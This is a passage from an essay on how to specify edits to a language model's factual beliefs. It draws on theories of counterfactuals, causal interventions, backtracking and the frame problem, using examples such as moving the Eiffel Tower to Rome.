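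The example of a fair coin that nobody flips supports Stalnaker's view. Most people think there is a 50% chance that the coin would have landed heads if flipped, and a 50% chance that it would have landed tails. These possibilities exclude each other, so the chance that one of the two claims is true is 100%. On Lewis's view, both claims are false. Stalnaker explains ties by saying that our idea of closeness is vague, so nothing determines which world is closest. On either view, someone writing a specification should leave the tower's site open.

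They also disagreed about whether there is always a closest world. Suppose an edit says only that the tower is taller than its actual 330 metres. A world where it is 330.5 metres tall is closer than one where it is 331, and there is always a closer one. Lewis, whose own example was a line one inch long, concluded that some suppositions have no closest world. Stalnaker replied that in most contexts such tiny differences don't count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* describes an objection to Lewis's position. On his view, for any height above 330 metres, the tower would be shorter than that height if the edit were true. Together, these claims imply that the tower would be no taller than it is now, which contradicts the supposition. An editor can avoid the dispute by stating a height.

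Both definitions have a practical consequence that is easy to miss. An editor might list the consequences of an edit, then treat each of them as a new edit and list its consequences too. Stalnaker gave an example in which this goes wrong, about J. Edgar Hoover, the fiercely patriotic director of the FBI:

- If Hoover had been born in Russia, he would have been a communist.
- If Hoover had been a communist, he would have been a traitor to his country.
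- Therefore, if Hoover had been born in Russia, he would have been a traitor to his country.

The first two sentences are plausible, but the third is not. In the closest worlds where Hoover is a communist, he is still an American, but the first sentence is about different worlds. To make the inference safe, the editor has to include the original edit in the condition at each step. "If p, then q" and "if p and q, then r" together imply "if p, then r".

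Adding a detail to an edit can also reverse its consequences. A match would light if someone struck it, but not if someone struck it in a room without oxygen. Similarly, the Eiffel Tower would be in Italy if it were in Rome, but not if it were in Rome and France had annexed the city.

### Why counting changed facts fails

The most obvious way to measure closeness is to count the facts that differ. The three lists below show facts that an editor might use to decide between putting the tower in Italy and putting Rome in France, either of which would make the edit true.

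| Facts on the list | Number that change if the tower is in Italy | Number that change if Rome is in France |
|---|---|---|
| The tower is in France. Rome is in Italy. | 1 | 1 |
| The same two, plus: The Colosseum is in Italy. The Trevi Fountain is in Italy. | 1 | 3 |
| The same two, plus: French law applies inside the tower. The tower is on France's register of historic monuments. | 3 | 1 |

The first list gives a tie, the second favours putting the tower in Italy, and the third favours putting Rome in France. The editor therefore has to judge which facts matter before counting them. The second list may seem the fairest because much more depends on which country Rome is in, and choosing it for that reason is one such judgement. A longer list wouldn't remove the problem, since anyone can split one fact into several.

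Weighting the facts is no easier. In 2010 Michael Morreau used Arrow's theorem, a result about the difficulty of combining voters' preferences, to argue that there is no satisfactory way to combine similarities in different respects into a single measure. Corrêa and de Oliveira (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis by Algorithmic Complexity*, try to avoid the problem by encoding the state of the world as a string of zeros and ones and looking for the shortest program that would produce the altered string. They leave out irrelevant facts, such as those about the star system Alpha Centauri when the question concerns a local event. An editor who wanted the measure in order to determine which facts are relevant would therefore still need someone to decide that first.

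### Lewis's ranking

Lewis first understood closeness as overall similarity in the everyday sense. In 1975 Kit Fine showed that this gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose President Nixon had a button for launching nuclear missiles at the Soviet Union but never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. In one world where he presses it, the missiles launch and the war kills millions. In another, a tiny violation of the laws of nature stops the signal in the wire, and life goes on much as it actually did. The second world is far more like ours in the everyday sense, so Lewis's theory implied that there would have been no war.

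Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied with a ranking of what counts towards closeness. In order of importance, it asks for:

1. no large, widespread violations of the laws of nature;
2. as large a region of space and time as possible in which the world matches ours perfectly;
3. no small, local violations of those laws either.

Fourth and last, approximate similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing, even where people care about those facts very much.

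In the world with the war, history matches ours perfectly until just before Nixon presses the button. One small miracle, Lewis's word for a violation of the laws of nature, makes him press it, and everything after that happens lawfully. The world without the war needs a second small miracle to stop the signal. Even then, it matches our world only approximately, because Nixon remembers pressing the button and his fingerprint is on it. Removing every such trace would take a large miracle, so the world with the war is closer to ours.

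The ranking also does better than counting on the Eiffel Tower. Suppose the edit says that the tower is in Rome today. History should match ours perfectly for as long as possible, so the tower stood in Paris in 1889 and in 1950, and somebody decided to move it only recently. The tower has to reach Rome in every world where the edit is true, but for it to remain in France, history would have to depart from ours a second time so that France could acquire Rome. The tower is therefore in Italy, whatever facts are on the editor's list.

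This argument used a date that the edit doesn't contain. Lewis considered a simpler method for suppositions about a particular time. It keeps history the same until shortly before that time, allows a short transition, and then lets events follow the laws of nature. He pointed out that this method doesn't cover suppositions without a date, such as "if kangaroos had no tails". "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" has no date either, and the choice of date changes the answers. If the supposition is about the 1880s, the tower never stood in Paris. The World's Fair probably still took place there with a different entrance, because its organisers were already planning a fair in Paris when they chose the tower's design.

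The transition is necessary because a match a foot away from its box has to reach the box before it can be struck. Lewis thought there might be several ways for a transition to go, and no fact about which would happen. Similarly, an edit that moves the tower to Rome doesn't settle who ordered the move or whether the iron went by rail or by sea.

*A Logic of Stability* (Esteves, 2025) measures the distance between two worlds by how much history they share. Each world is a sequence of events in time order, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. The distance between two worlds is 1/2ⁿ, where n is the position of the first event on which they differ. If the actual world is (1, 1, 1), then (1, 0, 0) is at a distance of 1/4 and (0, 1, 1) is at a distance of 1/2. The second world is further away even though it differs in only one event and the first differs in two. By this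 measure, a world where engineers moved the tower last year is closer to ours than one where Eiffel built it in Rome, no matter how similar the Rome world looks to ours today.

Lewis's ranking has well-known problems. Suppose you decline a bet that a coin will land heads, and it lands heads. You would naturally say that you would have won if you had taken the bet, which assumes that the coin would still have landed heads even though the toss came after your decision. But the ranking gives little or no weight to matching particular facts after history has changed. Lewis admitted that he didn't know what to make of such cases. They matter for editing because an edit that gives a footballer a new club in July shouldn't change the winning lottery numbers in August. In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga argues that the ranking often fails even to keep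 the past fixed, because of how irreversible physical processes behave.

Another approach is to state which facts to hold fixed. Girard and Triplett (2016), in *Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning*, write [p, Γ]q for a counterfactual with a list Γ of statements whose truth values must not change. It is true if q holds in the closest worlds where p is true and every statement in Γ has the same truth value as in our world. In Fine's example, Γ would contain "a miracle prevents the launch". This statement is false in our world, so it must stay false, which rules out the world where the signal fails. The war then follows even if closeness is just everyday similarity.

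Girard and Triplett also tried generating the list automatically by holding fixed every basic statement that the counterfactual doesn't mention. In their model of the Nixon case, this keeps both "a miracle prevents the launch" and "the missile launches" false, which leaves no world in which Nixon presses the button. The counterfactual is then true, but so is the claim that pressing the button would not have led to war. An instruction to move the tower to Rome and keep everything else the same fails for a similar reason, because "everything else" includes both which country the tower is in and which country Rome is in.

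### Changing one variable in a causal model

A causal model makes the choice of fixed facts more systematic. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern, 2018) explains that such a model represents the world as a set of variables. Factors outside the model determine the values of some variables, and equations determine the rest.

His example is a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it doesn't, and let M be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match and 0 if he doesn't. If either is enough to start a fire, the equation for the fire is F = max(L, M). If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, the equation is F = min(L, M). To find out what would have happened without lightning, one replaces the equation for L with L = 0 and solves the other equations again. This is called an intervention. The dry forest then burns only if the arsonist drops a match, and the wet forest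 doesn't burn at all.

An intervention cuts the edited variable off from its causes. Those causes keep their values, and only the variables downstream of the edit can change.

For example, a small causal model of Lionel Messi's 2023 move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami might have four variables, with arrows from birthplace to team and from team to both league and residence. Birthplace points to team because where players grow up affects which clubs notice them. The edit replaces the equation for the team.

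| Variable | What determines it before the edit | Value before | What determines it after the edit | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | Factors outside the model | Rosario, Argentina | Unchanged | Rosario, Argentina |
| Team | Birthplace and other factors, such as contract offers | Paris Saint-Germain | The edit | Inter Miami |
| League | The league in which the team plays | Ligue 1 | Unchanged | Major League Soccer |
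| Residence | The team's city and family choices | Paris area | Unchanged | Miami area |

The league must change because a team's league is a matter of record. The residence is less certain to change, since a player can live far from the club. The birthplace stays the same because no arrow leads to it from the team. August's lottery numbers stay the same for the same reason, as does the result of the coin toss if nothing about the toss depends on the bet. The method thus assumes that facts persist unless something changes them, which is a form of common-sense inertia.

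Halpern proved that causal models without feedback loops correspond exactly to a particular class of Lewis's models, provided that suppositions contain no "or". So for simple edits the two approaches don't conflict, and drawing a causal graph specifies which worlds are closest. The graph is usually easier to check than a ranking of worlds, because a reader can point to a specific arrow that seems wrong.

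But someone still has to draw the graph, and a language model has beliefs about far more things than anyone could include. Goodman's problem may also return, because an equation such as the one for Messi's residence seems to describe where he would live if he played for another club, which is itself a counterfactual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unsettled whether such equations can be understood in any other way.

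### Reasoning back to causes

Interventions give odd results when an edit concerns an effect instead of its cause. Suppose the edit had been "Messi plays in Major League Soccer". An intervention sets the league and cuts the arrow from team to league. Messi then plays in Major League Soccer but still plays for Paris Saint-Germain and lives in Paris. Any sensible editor would want his team to change too, even though the team is upstream of the league in the graph.

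Backtracking is reasoning from an effect to what must have caused it. Lewis illustrated it with two men, Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. Both arguments sound reasonable. Lewis thought that we normally use the first, which holds the past fixed, but switch to backtracking when someone offers an argument that needs it.

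*Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (De Aguas and Jullum, 2026) compares the two methods using causal models. An intervention replaces an equation and keeps the background factors, while backtracking keeps all the equations and looks for different background factors that would make the supposition true. Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) proposed a version of backtracking that uses a function B(u\*|u), the plausibility of an alternative background u\* when the actual one is u. A common choice makes B proportional to exp(−β d(u\*, u)), where d is the distance between the two backgrounds and β controls how strongly the function favours small differences.

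Full backtracking can change too much, because it lets any background factor differ. To put Messi in an American league, it could make him a native of Florida. De Aguas and Jullum propose that the modeller choose which background factors may differ and hold the others at their actual values. They call the factors that may differ the "scope". Their term covers the causes that may vary while someone works out the consequences, whereas the scope of an edit covers the beliefs that should end up different.

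In the Messi example, if only the factors behind his choice of team may vary, his birthplace stays Rosario and his team becomes some club in Major League Soccer, though the edit doesn't determine which. If no factors may vary, the edit is impossible, because the equations and the actual background put him in Ligue 1. De Aguas and Jullum prove that, under a mild condition on the plausibility function, letting more factors vary never makes a possible supposition impossible. An editor could therefore start with a small group of variable factors and add to it until the edit becomes possible. De Aguas and Jullum designed the method for explaining automated decisions, where features such as a person's age or place of birth often have to stay fixed. It would need testing on edits to language models.

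The choice of method depends partly on the kind of edit. An intervention suits an edit that records a change, since Messi's transfer to Miami doesn't alter anything that led up to it. Backtracking suits many corrections, since a model that was wrong about Messi's league was probably wrong about his team too.

### What people hold fixed

Theories of counterfactuals are partly theories of how people reason, so one can test them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment that Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion published in 2018. A light has two switches, A and B, and is on only when both are in the same position. At the moment both are up, so the light is on. The participants judged two sentences:

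- If switch A or switch B were down, the light would be off.
- If switch A and switch B were not both up, the light would be off.

The two suppositions are logically equivalent, since both are true exactly when at least one switch is down. But participants found the first sentence much more acceptable than the second. For the first, they seem to have imagined one switch down and the other unchanged. For the second, they seem to have also considered both switches being down, in which case the light would be on.

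This result is hard to reconcile with the rule of minimal change. Moving one switch is a smaller change than moving two, so the closest worlds should be those where only one is down, and the second sentence should be true. Apparently people don't always hold as much fixed as they can. The result also conflicts with the belief revision postulate of Extensionality, under which rewording an edit makes no difference. Some later studies suggest that the effect depends on the exact phrasing, so it would be unwise to build a theory of editing on it. An editor can avoid the ambiguity by stating the new position of each switch instead of denying the old combination.

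### Two edits that defeat both methods

Hase and colleagues ask what else a model should believe after it is edited to believe that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both men might be American, both might be Canadian, or both might come from some other country. If closeness to the actual world depends on how many nationalities change, the third possibility is further away because it changes two. The first two are still tied, since making Trudeau American and making Obama Canadian each change one.

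The example is based on one by Quine about the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian or would Verdi have been French? Lewis holds that neither answer is true, because Bizet is Italian in some of the closest possible worlds and Verdi is French in others. Stalnaker holds that one answer is true, but that closeness is too vague to settle which. Shaffer (2016), in *What If Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?*, rejects the appeal to vagueness and argues that the explanation is purely epistemic. None of these views gives an editor a reason to choose one answer over the other.

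Causal models don't help either. An intervention has to set particular variables to particular values, but "compatriots" describes a relation between two variables, which several combinations of values would satisfy. Halpern notes that there is no obvious way to interpret a supposition with an "or" in it. The editor could let only the causes of one man's nationality vary, but the choice of which man decides the answer in advance. Both men turn out Canadian if the causes of Obama's nationality may vary, and American if the causes of Trudeau's may.

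The other example from Hase and colleagues is the edit "The moon is made of cheese", which they don't suggest for a deployed model. Changing a model's most central beliefs is a good test of an editing method, and the consequences of such edits are the hardest to work out. Anyone specifying this one would have to work out how it changes the history of the whole solar system, what the Apollo astronauts brought back, and whether they lied about it.

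We can at least describe the candidate worlds in the compatriots example, but Lewis's ranking offers only bad options for the cheese example. If the Moon turned to cheese last week, that would have taken a very large miracle, which counts most heavily against a world in the ranking. If the Moon was always cheese, history has differed from ours since the Moon formed, and there may never have been any astronauts. We could set the Moon's composition to cheese in a causal model and recalculate its mass, its gravity and the tides on Earth. But the equations are based on what we know about rock, and nobody knows whether they would hold for a ball of cheese thousands of kilometres across.

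The question about Apollo is easier to answer once the editor states what kind of edit it is. If the moon being made of cheese is a supposition, the astronauts would presumably have brought back cheese and said so. If the edit corrects an error, the reports of moon rock remain in place as part of the evidence, so someone must have been lying or mistaken. This settles only one of an enormous number of questions. For an edit such as "2 + 2 = 5", Hase and colleagues think it may be reasonable not to require any procedure to handle it. Lewis's definition doesn't help there, because it makes every counterfactual with an impossible supposition true.

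### Must change, must stay and open

Earlier work on model editing generally used two labels for related facts. Hase and colleagues mention "entailed" and "neutral" in one scheme, and "in-scope" and "out-of-scope" in another. An edited model should change its answers to entailed or in-scope questions and keep its answers to neutral or out-of-scope ones. Neither label suits the question of Obama's nationality after an edit that makes him and Trudeau compatriots. A model that makes Trudeau American fails the test if the label is "must change", and a model that makes Obama Canadian fails if it is "must stay", even though both have done what the edit asked.

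A specification therefore needs three labels:

- **Must change:** all the closest worlds give the same answer, and it differs from the model's present answer.
- **Must stay:** all the closest worlds give the model's present answer.
- **Open:** the closest worlds give different answers, or nobody can say what they are like.

The table applies the labels to the edits in this section.

| Edit | Must change | Must stay | Open |
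|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome last year | The tower's country | Where the tower stood in 1950; Rome's country | Where in Rome it stands; how it got there |
| Messi has joined Inter Miami | His league | His birthplace | His exact address |
| Obama and Trudeau are compatriots | Whether they share a nationality | The capital of Canada | Which nationality they share |
| The Moon is made of cheese (as a supposition) | What the Moon is made of | The sum of 2 and 2 | The strength of the tides; the history of the solar system |

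A model's answers to open questions must still fit together. After the compatriots edit, a model may say that Obama is Canadian, that Trudeau is American, or that it doesn't know. But it may not describe Obama as solely American in one conversation and Trudeau as solely Canadian in the next. A specification should therefore state which open questions depend on one another, so that a tester can check those answers for consistency.

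## Saying what should stay the same

Most of what a model believes has nothing to do with any given edit. If engineers edit a model to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, its beliefs about the boiling point of water, the plot of *Hamlet* and the city of the Louvre must all stay the same, along with more others than anyone could write down. Researchers in artificial intelligence met the same difficulty, known as the frame problem, in the 1960s, when they used logic to work out what a robot's actions would do. They could easily state what an action changed, but they had no short way to state what it left unchanged.

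### Why nobody can list everything that stays

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the problem in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules:

- After someone paints object x with colour c, the colour of x is c.
- After someone moves object x to position p, the position of x is p.

Suppose object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden. But if the only rules are that painting an object changes its colour and moving it changes its location, they prove only that A is in the garden, because moving it might also have changed its colour.

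The obvious fix is to add frame conditions, which state that a given action doesn't change a given property. This example needs one stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour and another stating that painting it doesn't change its position. With M actions and N properties, there are M × N pairs. Most actions don't change most properties, so nearly every pair needs its own frame condition. A hundred actions and a thousand properties would need almost 100,000 frame conditions.

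Listing everything that should stay the same is just as impractical for edits. A specification covering 50 relations, such as a footballer's club, league and birthplace, could need up to 2,450 statements like "changing a player's club does not change the player's birthplace". Those statements would cover only facts about the player whose club changed, not facts about anyone else.

Frame conditions also have exceptions. Moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour. Changing a player's club almost never changes the player's nationality, but a player who joins a foreign club occasionally settles in that country and becomes a citizen.

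### Assuming that things stay as they are

The alternative is a single default for every action and property. Under the common sense law of inertia, a reasoner assumes that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

Classical logic can't express this law because it is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A default has to work differently, since the reasoner must withdraw "A is still blue" on learning about the pot of paint. Logicians therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, gives the rule that Raymond Reiter's default logic uses:

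Holds(f, s) : Holds(f, Result(α, s)) / Holds(f, Result(α, s))

The part before the colon means that fact f holds in situation s. The part between the colon and the slash means that one can consistently assume that f still holds after action α. If both conditions are met, the reasoner concludes that f still holds. This one rule replaces the list of frame conditions.

The equivalent in an edit specification is a sentence such as "Every belief stays as it is unless this specification, or something that follows from it, requires a change." A reviewer who later finds an exception can add it without rewriting anything else.

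### Why the smallest change can be the wrong one

McCarthy proposed a slightly different way to formalize inertia, which labels each failure of a fact to persist as an abnormality and accepts only the histories that minimize abnormalities. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that this fails on a simple story, now known as the Yale shooting problem. Fred is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots Fred. Under the rules, loading a gun makes it loaded, and shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, but no rule gives waiting any effect.

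Fred should die, but two histories fit the rules:

| Moment | Expected history | Unwanted history |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Gun loaded, Fred alive |
| After waiting | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Gun not loaded, Fred alive |
| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| The one fact that fails to persist | Fred is alive | The gun is loaded |

Each history contains one abnormality, so minimizing abnormalities can't favour either history. We can therefore conclude only that Fred is alive or dead at the end. Hanks and McDermott got the same result with three non-monotonic logics and two ways of representing time.

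An edit can produce the same tie. Suppose a model believes that an undamaged painting was in a warehouse on 2 May, and an edit adds that a fire destroyed the warehouse and everything in it on 3 May. The fire may have destroyed the painting, or someone may have moved it out overnight, so that it survived. In each case, one belief about the painting no longer holds after 2 May, so counting changed facts doesn't settle which happened, even if everyone agrees on which facts to count.

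The problem with the unwanted history is that the gun becomes empty though nothing unloads it. Hanks and McDermott noticed that people reach the expected history by starting at the earliest moment and assuming at each step that things persist. To reach the other one, they would have to start at the end, assume that Fred survives, and infer that the gun must have been empty. Yoav Shoham therefore proposed preferring histories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, much as Lewis's ranking favours worlds that match ours for as long as possible. This preference isn't always right. If several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to think somebody had unloaded the gun.

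Hanks and McDermott concluded more generally that the real theory was the preference for late abnormalities, and that the logic was only a way of writing it down. In a specification, "change as little as possible" is likewise only a way of writing down a preference about which changes to avoid.

### Listing what could change each fact

In 1991 Reiter published a solution that works from the properties instead of the actions. For each property, the designer lists everything that could make it true and everything that could make it false. A successor state axiom then states that the property holds after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it held before and the action doesn't make it false. In symbols:

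F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here do(a, s) is the situation after action a in situation s, γ⁺ is the condition under which a makes F true, and γ⁻ is the condition under which a makes F false.

The axiom for the gun is that the gun is loaded after an action if the action loaded it, or if it was already loaded and the action did not unload it. Waiting does not unload the gun, so it stays loaded and Fred dies. The designer needs N such axioms, one for each property, instead of nearly M × N frame conditions.

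An edit specification can use the same format, with one row for each relation.

| Relation | An edit changes it only if the edit… |
|---|---|
| A building's country | moves the building to a city in another country, or moves its city into another country |
| A footballer's league | gives the player a club in another league, or puts the player's club in another league |
| A building's height | adds that someone altered the building, or corrects the height itself |
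| A person's birthplace | corrects the birthplace itself |

The first row covers both an edit that moves the tower to Rome and an edit in which France annexes Rome, though whoever wrote the row may have meant only one.

This method works only if the lists are complete. Lenhart Schubert discusses this worry about a closely related method that lists every possible explanation for a change. In a simple world, a wall changes colour only if someone paints or wallpapers it. In a richer one, someone might also spray, tile or panel it, or it might decay. Schubert grants that a richer world is likely to require new axioms. The table above is already incomplete, because a footballer can retire and a league can change its name.

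The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the frame problem in logic "more-or-less solved", and this is a common view. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, recounts that Reiter's default rule was distrusted for years, until work on logic programming and on programs that solve logical constraints vindicated it. By 2001 it was in practical use. As an example, Lifschitz (2012), in *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem*, gives a few lines of code from the RCS/USA Advisor, in which a wire keeps its signal from one moment to the next unless the program can show otherwise.

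Gryz doubts that logicians solved the frame problem. He thinks researchers lost interest because they stopped believing that logic could solve it, and he points to the absence of the thinking machines that a solution should have made possible. Capable machines have since arrived, but they came from training neural networks and not from better axioms, so their success doesn't show whether the logicians succeeded. It does fit Gryz's suggestion that the only way past the frame problem may be to avoid it.

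### The spoon in the cup

Any full solution also has to deal with the indirect effects of a change. Logicians call this the ramification problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. But the rule for moving cups only updates the cup's location, so by default the robot will go on believing that the spoon is in the cupboard.

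Besides adding a general law that anything inside a container is wherever the container is, the designer has to specify which beliefs depend on which. The robot starts with two beliefs about the spoon, that it is in the cup and that it is in the cupboard. Once the cup has left the cupboard, the law implies that they can't both still be true. Inertia supports each of them equally, so the robot might conclude that the spoon jumped out of the cup and stayed behind. If the spoon is in the cupboard only because it is in the cup, inertia should apply to "the spoon is in the cup", and the robot should work out from that where the spoon is now. A belief base makes the same distinction between basic beliefs and those derived from them.

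If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the restaurants inside it move too, even though the edit doesn't mention them. The tower's country depends on its city, so it should not have its own default. Other indirect effects are easier to miss because questions about them don't mention the tower. For example, once the tower is gone, the tallest structure in Paris is the Montparnasse Tower.

An early proposal was that a planning program should assume an action changes only what its definition explicitly lists. Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, objects that nobody ever does just one thing. A robot that planned a midnight snack this way would carry a plate of turkey to the table and expect the turkey to still be in the kitchen. Its designers could patch the definition of "carry" or "plate", but Dennett expects each patch to create new problems.

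### How a reasoner could know that it has finished

Even if logicians can neatly state the consequences of an action once somebody has found them, a reasoner still has to find them and know when to stop looking. Many philosophers use "the frame problem" to mean this wider problem.

Dennett illustrated the frame problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb out with it. The designers make the next robot, R1D1, deduce all the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is working out how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. The third robot, R2D1, can tell relevant consequences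 from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb explodes.

R2D1 fails because deciding to ignore something also takes time. Dennett argues that better knowledge of the world would not have saved these robots. Even if R1D1 had known the correct probability of every effect of pulling the wagon, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb would stay on it, it might still not have found that number among the others in time.

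Drew McDermott, the co-author of the Yale shooting paper, described how most working programs avoid R2D1's fate. They update their records for the known changes and don't check the rest. This takes no computation for the facts that stay the same, but it leaves the spoon recorded as being in the cupboard.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that this strategy took too much for granted. A robot can safely leave the rest alone only if it has already found everything that changed, and he asked how it could ever know that. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Telling the robot to consider only what is relevant doesn't solve the problem, because relevance depends on what the robot is doing. When it takes a cup out of a cupboard, the relevant change is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf underneath is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard.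 Hubert Dreyfus added that a robot would have to recognize its context by some relevant features, but would need a wider context to tell which features were relevant, and so on without end.

Fodor also argued that no fact can be ruled out as irrelevant in advance, just as any discovery might turn out to bear on a scientific theory. Even the height of the Eiffel Tower, which seems safe to list under "must stay", could change if an edit moves the tower to Rome. Iron expands in the heat and Rome has hotter summers than Paris, so on a July afternoon the tower might well be slightly taller there. Someone could know both facts and never think of putting them together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a search engine can quickly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but somebody first has to realize that the two are worth searching for together.

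Fodor challenged the law of inertia, the assumption that most actions leave most properties unchanged. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" at any time when his refrigerator is on. Whenever he turns the refrigerator on or off, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon or stops being one. The law therefore holds only if somebody first excludes properties like this one.

A single edit can change an ordinary-sounding property of many things at once. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, every person and building in France stops being in the same country as the tower, and everyone and everything in Italy starts to be. A tester who asked only about this property would find that a correct edit changes millions of beliefs, while one who asked about heights and birthplaces would find that it changes hardly any. Claiming that an edit "leaves most beliefs alone" therefore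 means little until the tester states which questions count.

Gryz thinks fridgeons add nothing to the problem of relevance. The exact location of an elementary particle is a natural property that changes all the time, and we ignore it because it hardly ever matters to what we do. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, explain that fridgeons don't matter either because nothing further follows from the fact that a particle is a fridgeon. But if some food is in a refrigerator, it will keep longer and taste different, and those facts have consequences of their own. This reply works for the editing example too. Once a model has the tower's country right, it can work out whether the Louvre is in the same country whenever someone asks, so nobody needs to list those answers separately.

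Sperber and Wilson's main reply is that nobody meets Fodor's standard of rationality, or should want to. Someone cooking for their grandmother decides to make osso buco because they remember that she likes Italian food and praises a restaurant known for that dish. They have years of other evidence about her tastes, including perhaps a remark that good veal is hard to find, and they don't go through it all. It makes sense to weigh the benefit of further thinking against the effort, and to stop when more effort brings less benefit. Sperber and Wilson accept that this will sometimes end a line of thought just before it would have become useful.

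Fodor answered that human limits may explain why there has to be a boundary, but not where it should go. This seems right as an objection to a general theory of the mind. It matters less to someone specifying a single edit, because they can choose the boundary, write it down and take responsibility for what it leaves out.

Philosophers still disagree about the wider problem, including whether it is real. Dennett thought anyone who wants to explain how thinking works has to face it. Dreyfus thought it arises only for those who assume that intelligence consists of applying rules to stored facts, and that people never face it because they don't think that way.

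### Where the comparison with a neural network breaks down

The robot in these examples stores its beliefs as a list of sentences. Given enough time, it could check each one against what it had just done. A language model has no such list for an editor to check. The only way to find out whether the model still treats the Louvre as being in Paris is to ask it or examine its internal activity, and a differently worded question may get a different answer.

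In Reiter's logic, the default rule guarantees that a fact persists if no other rule touches it. A network has no such guarantee, because many facts depend on the same parameters, and a small change meant for one fact can alter unrelated ones. The Louvre edit, for example, also moved Barack Obama's origins to Rome. AlphaEdit is designed to make only changes that leave a sample of other knowledge alone, but that is a property of one method and has to be tested. Writing "everything else stays the same" in a specification sets a standard for the edited model but doesn't ensure that the model meets it.

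An edit to a model may also fail to produce the indirect effects it should. Once a programmer has written the law that things in a container move with it, a logical system will move the spoon every time the cup moves. A model may answer correctly when someone asks whether things in a cup move with the cup, and still fail to apply this to a fact that an editor has just changed in its weights. The same network can therefore keep a belief that should change, such as where the spoon is, and change one that should stay the same, such as the color of the walls. In-context editing is closer to the philosophers' problem, because the model reads the new fact and has to apply the relevant parts of its knowledge while it answers.

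The comparison is also weaker for edits that correct errors than for edits that record changes. Inertia is a sensible default for an edit that records a change, because most events leave most things unchanged. That reason doesn't apply to a correction, which doesn't describe an event. If a model has the wrong melting point for a metal because it learned from an unreliable table, its other beliefs from that table are suspect too, and keeping everything else the same could preserve many errors. A specification for a correction should therefore include whether the error was isolated, if that is known.

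### How far to follow the consequences

The work of tracing an edit's consequences grows quickly. If every changed fact affected ten others, there would be 1,110 facts to check within three steps of the edit and more than a million within six. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of "coherence at all cost". People who notice something puzzling don't usually work out everything that follows from it. They think for a while and then get on with other things, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. A model carrying out tasks for someone as an agent faces the same choice between keeping its beliefs consistent and doing its job.

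Editing methods are also hard to compare because they use different amounts of computation. In 2024, Hase and colleagues knew of no comparison that held computation equal, and they recommended controlling for it. Many methods at the time needed no more than 20 to 40 small training steps per edit. A future method might instead search through a model's related beliefs and correct each one, and it could score better just because it used more computation. For someone with thousands of facts to update, a method that uses less computation may be better even if it misses more.

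So a specification should state how far to follow the consequences of an edit. For an edit that records the tower's move to Rome, it might contain these instructions:

- Follow facts that depend on the tower's location by definition or by simple comparison as far as they go. These include its country, the city of its restaurants and the tallest structure in Paris.
- Follow its effects on people's behaviour for one step only. The number of tourists in each city is within the limit, but hotel prices and airline timetables are not.
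- Assume that all other beliefs stay as they are, and correct this document if someone finds a consequence that it missed.

The last instruction keeps testers from penalizing a model for a correct inference that its editor missed. Suppose the first instruction had not mentioned the tallest structure in Paris. A tester who assumed that every unlisted fact must stay the same would then mark "the Montparnasse Tower" as an error, although it is the right answer. A specification should therefore distinguish facts that somebody has checked and decided to keep from facts that stay the same only by default. Testers should count a change to a checked fact as a failure, but look at the reason for any other change before deciding whether it is one.

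## Adding the context that a one-sentence edit leaves out

Most editing methods receive only a sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in London", with no source, evidence or earlier conversation. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of missing context. Someone who read the same claim in a newspaper would also learn when the tower was moved, who moved it and which newspaper reported it. Without a conversation, the meaning of a claim can also be unclear. For example, speakers can't check whether "half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck" until they agree on what "paycheck to paycheck" means.

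The obvious remedy is to include more than the bare fact in the edit. Researchers have tried describing an event instead of stating the fact, and describing a whole world in which the fact is true.

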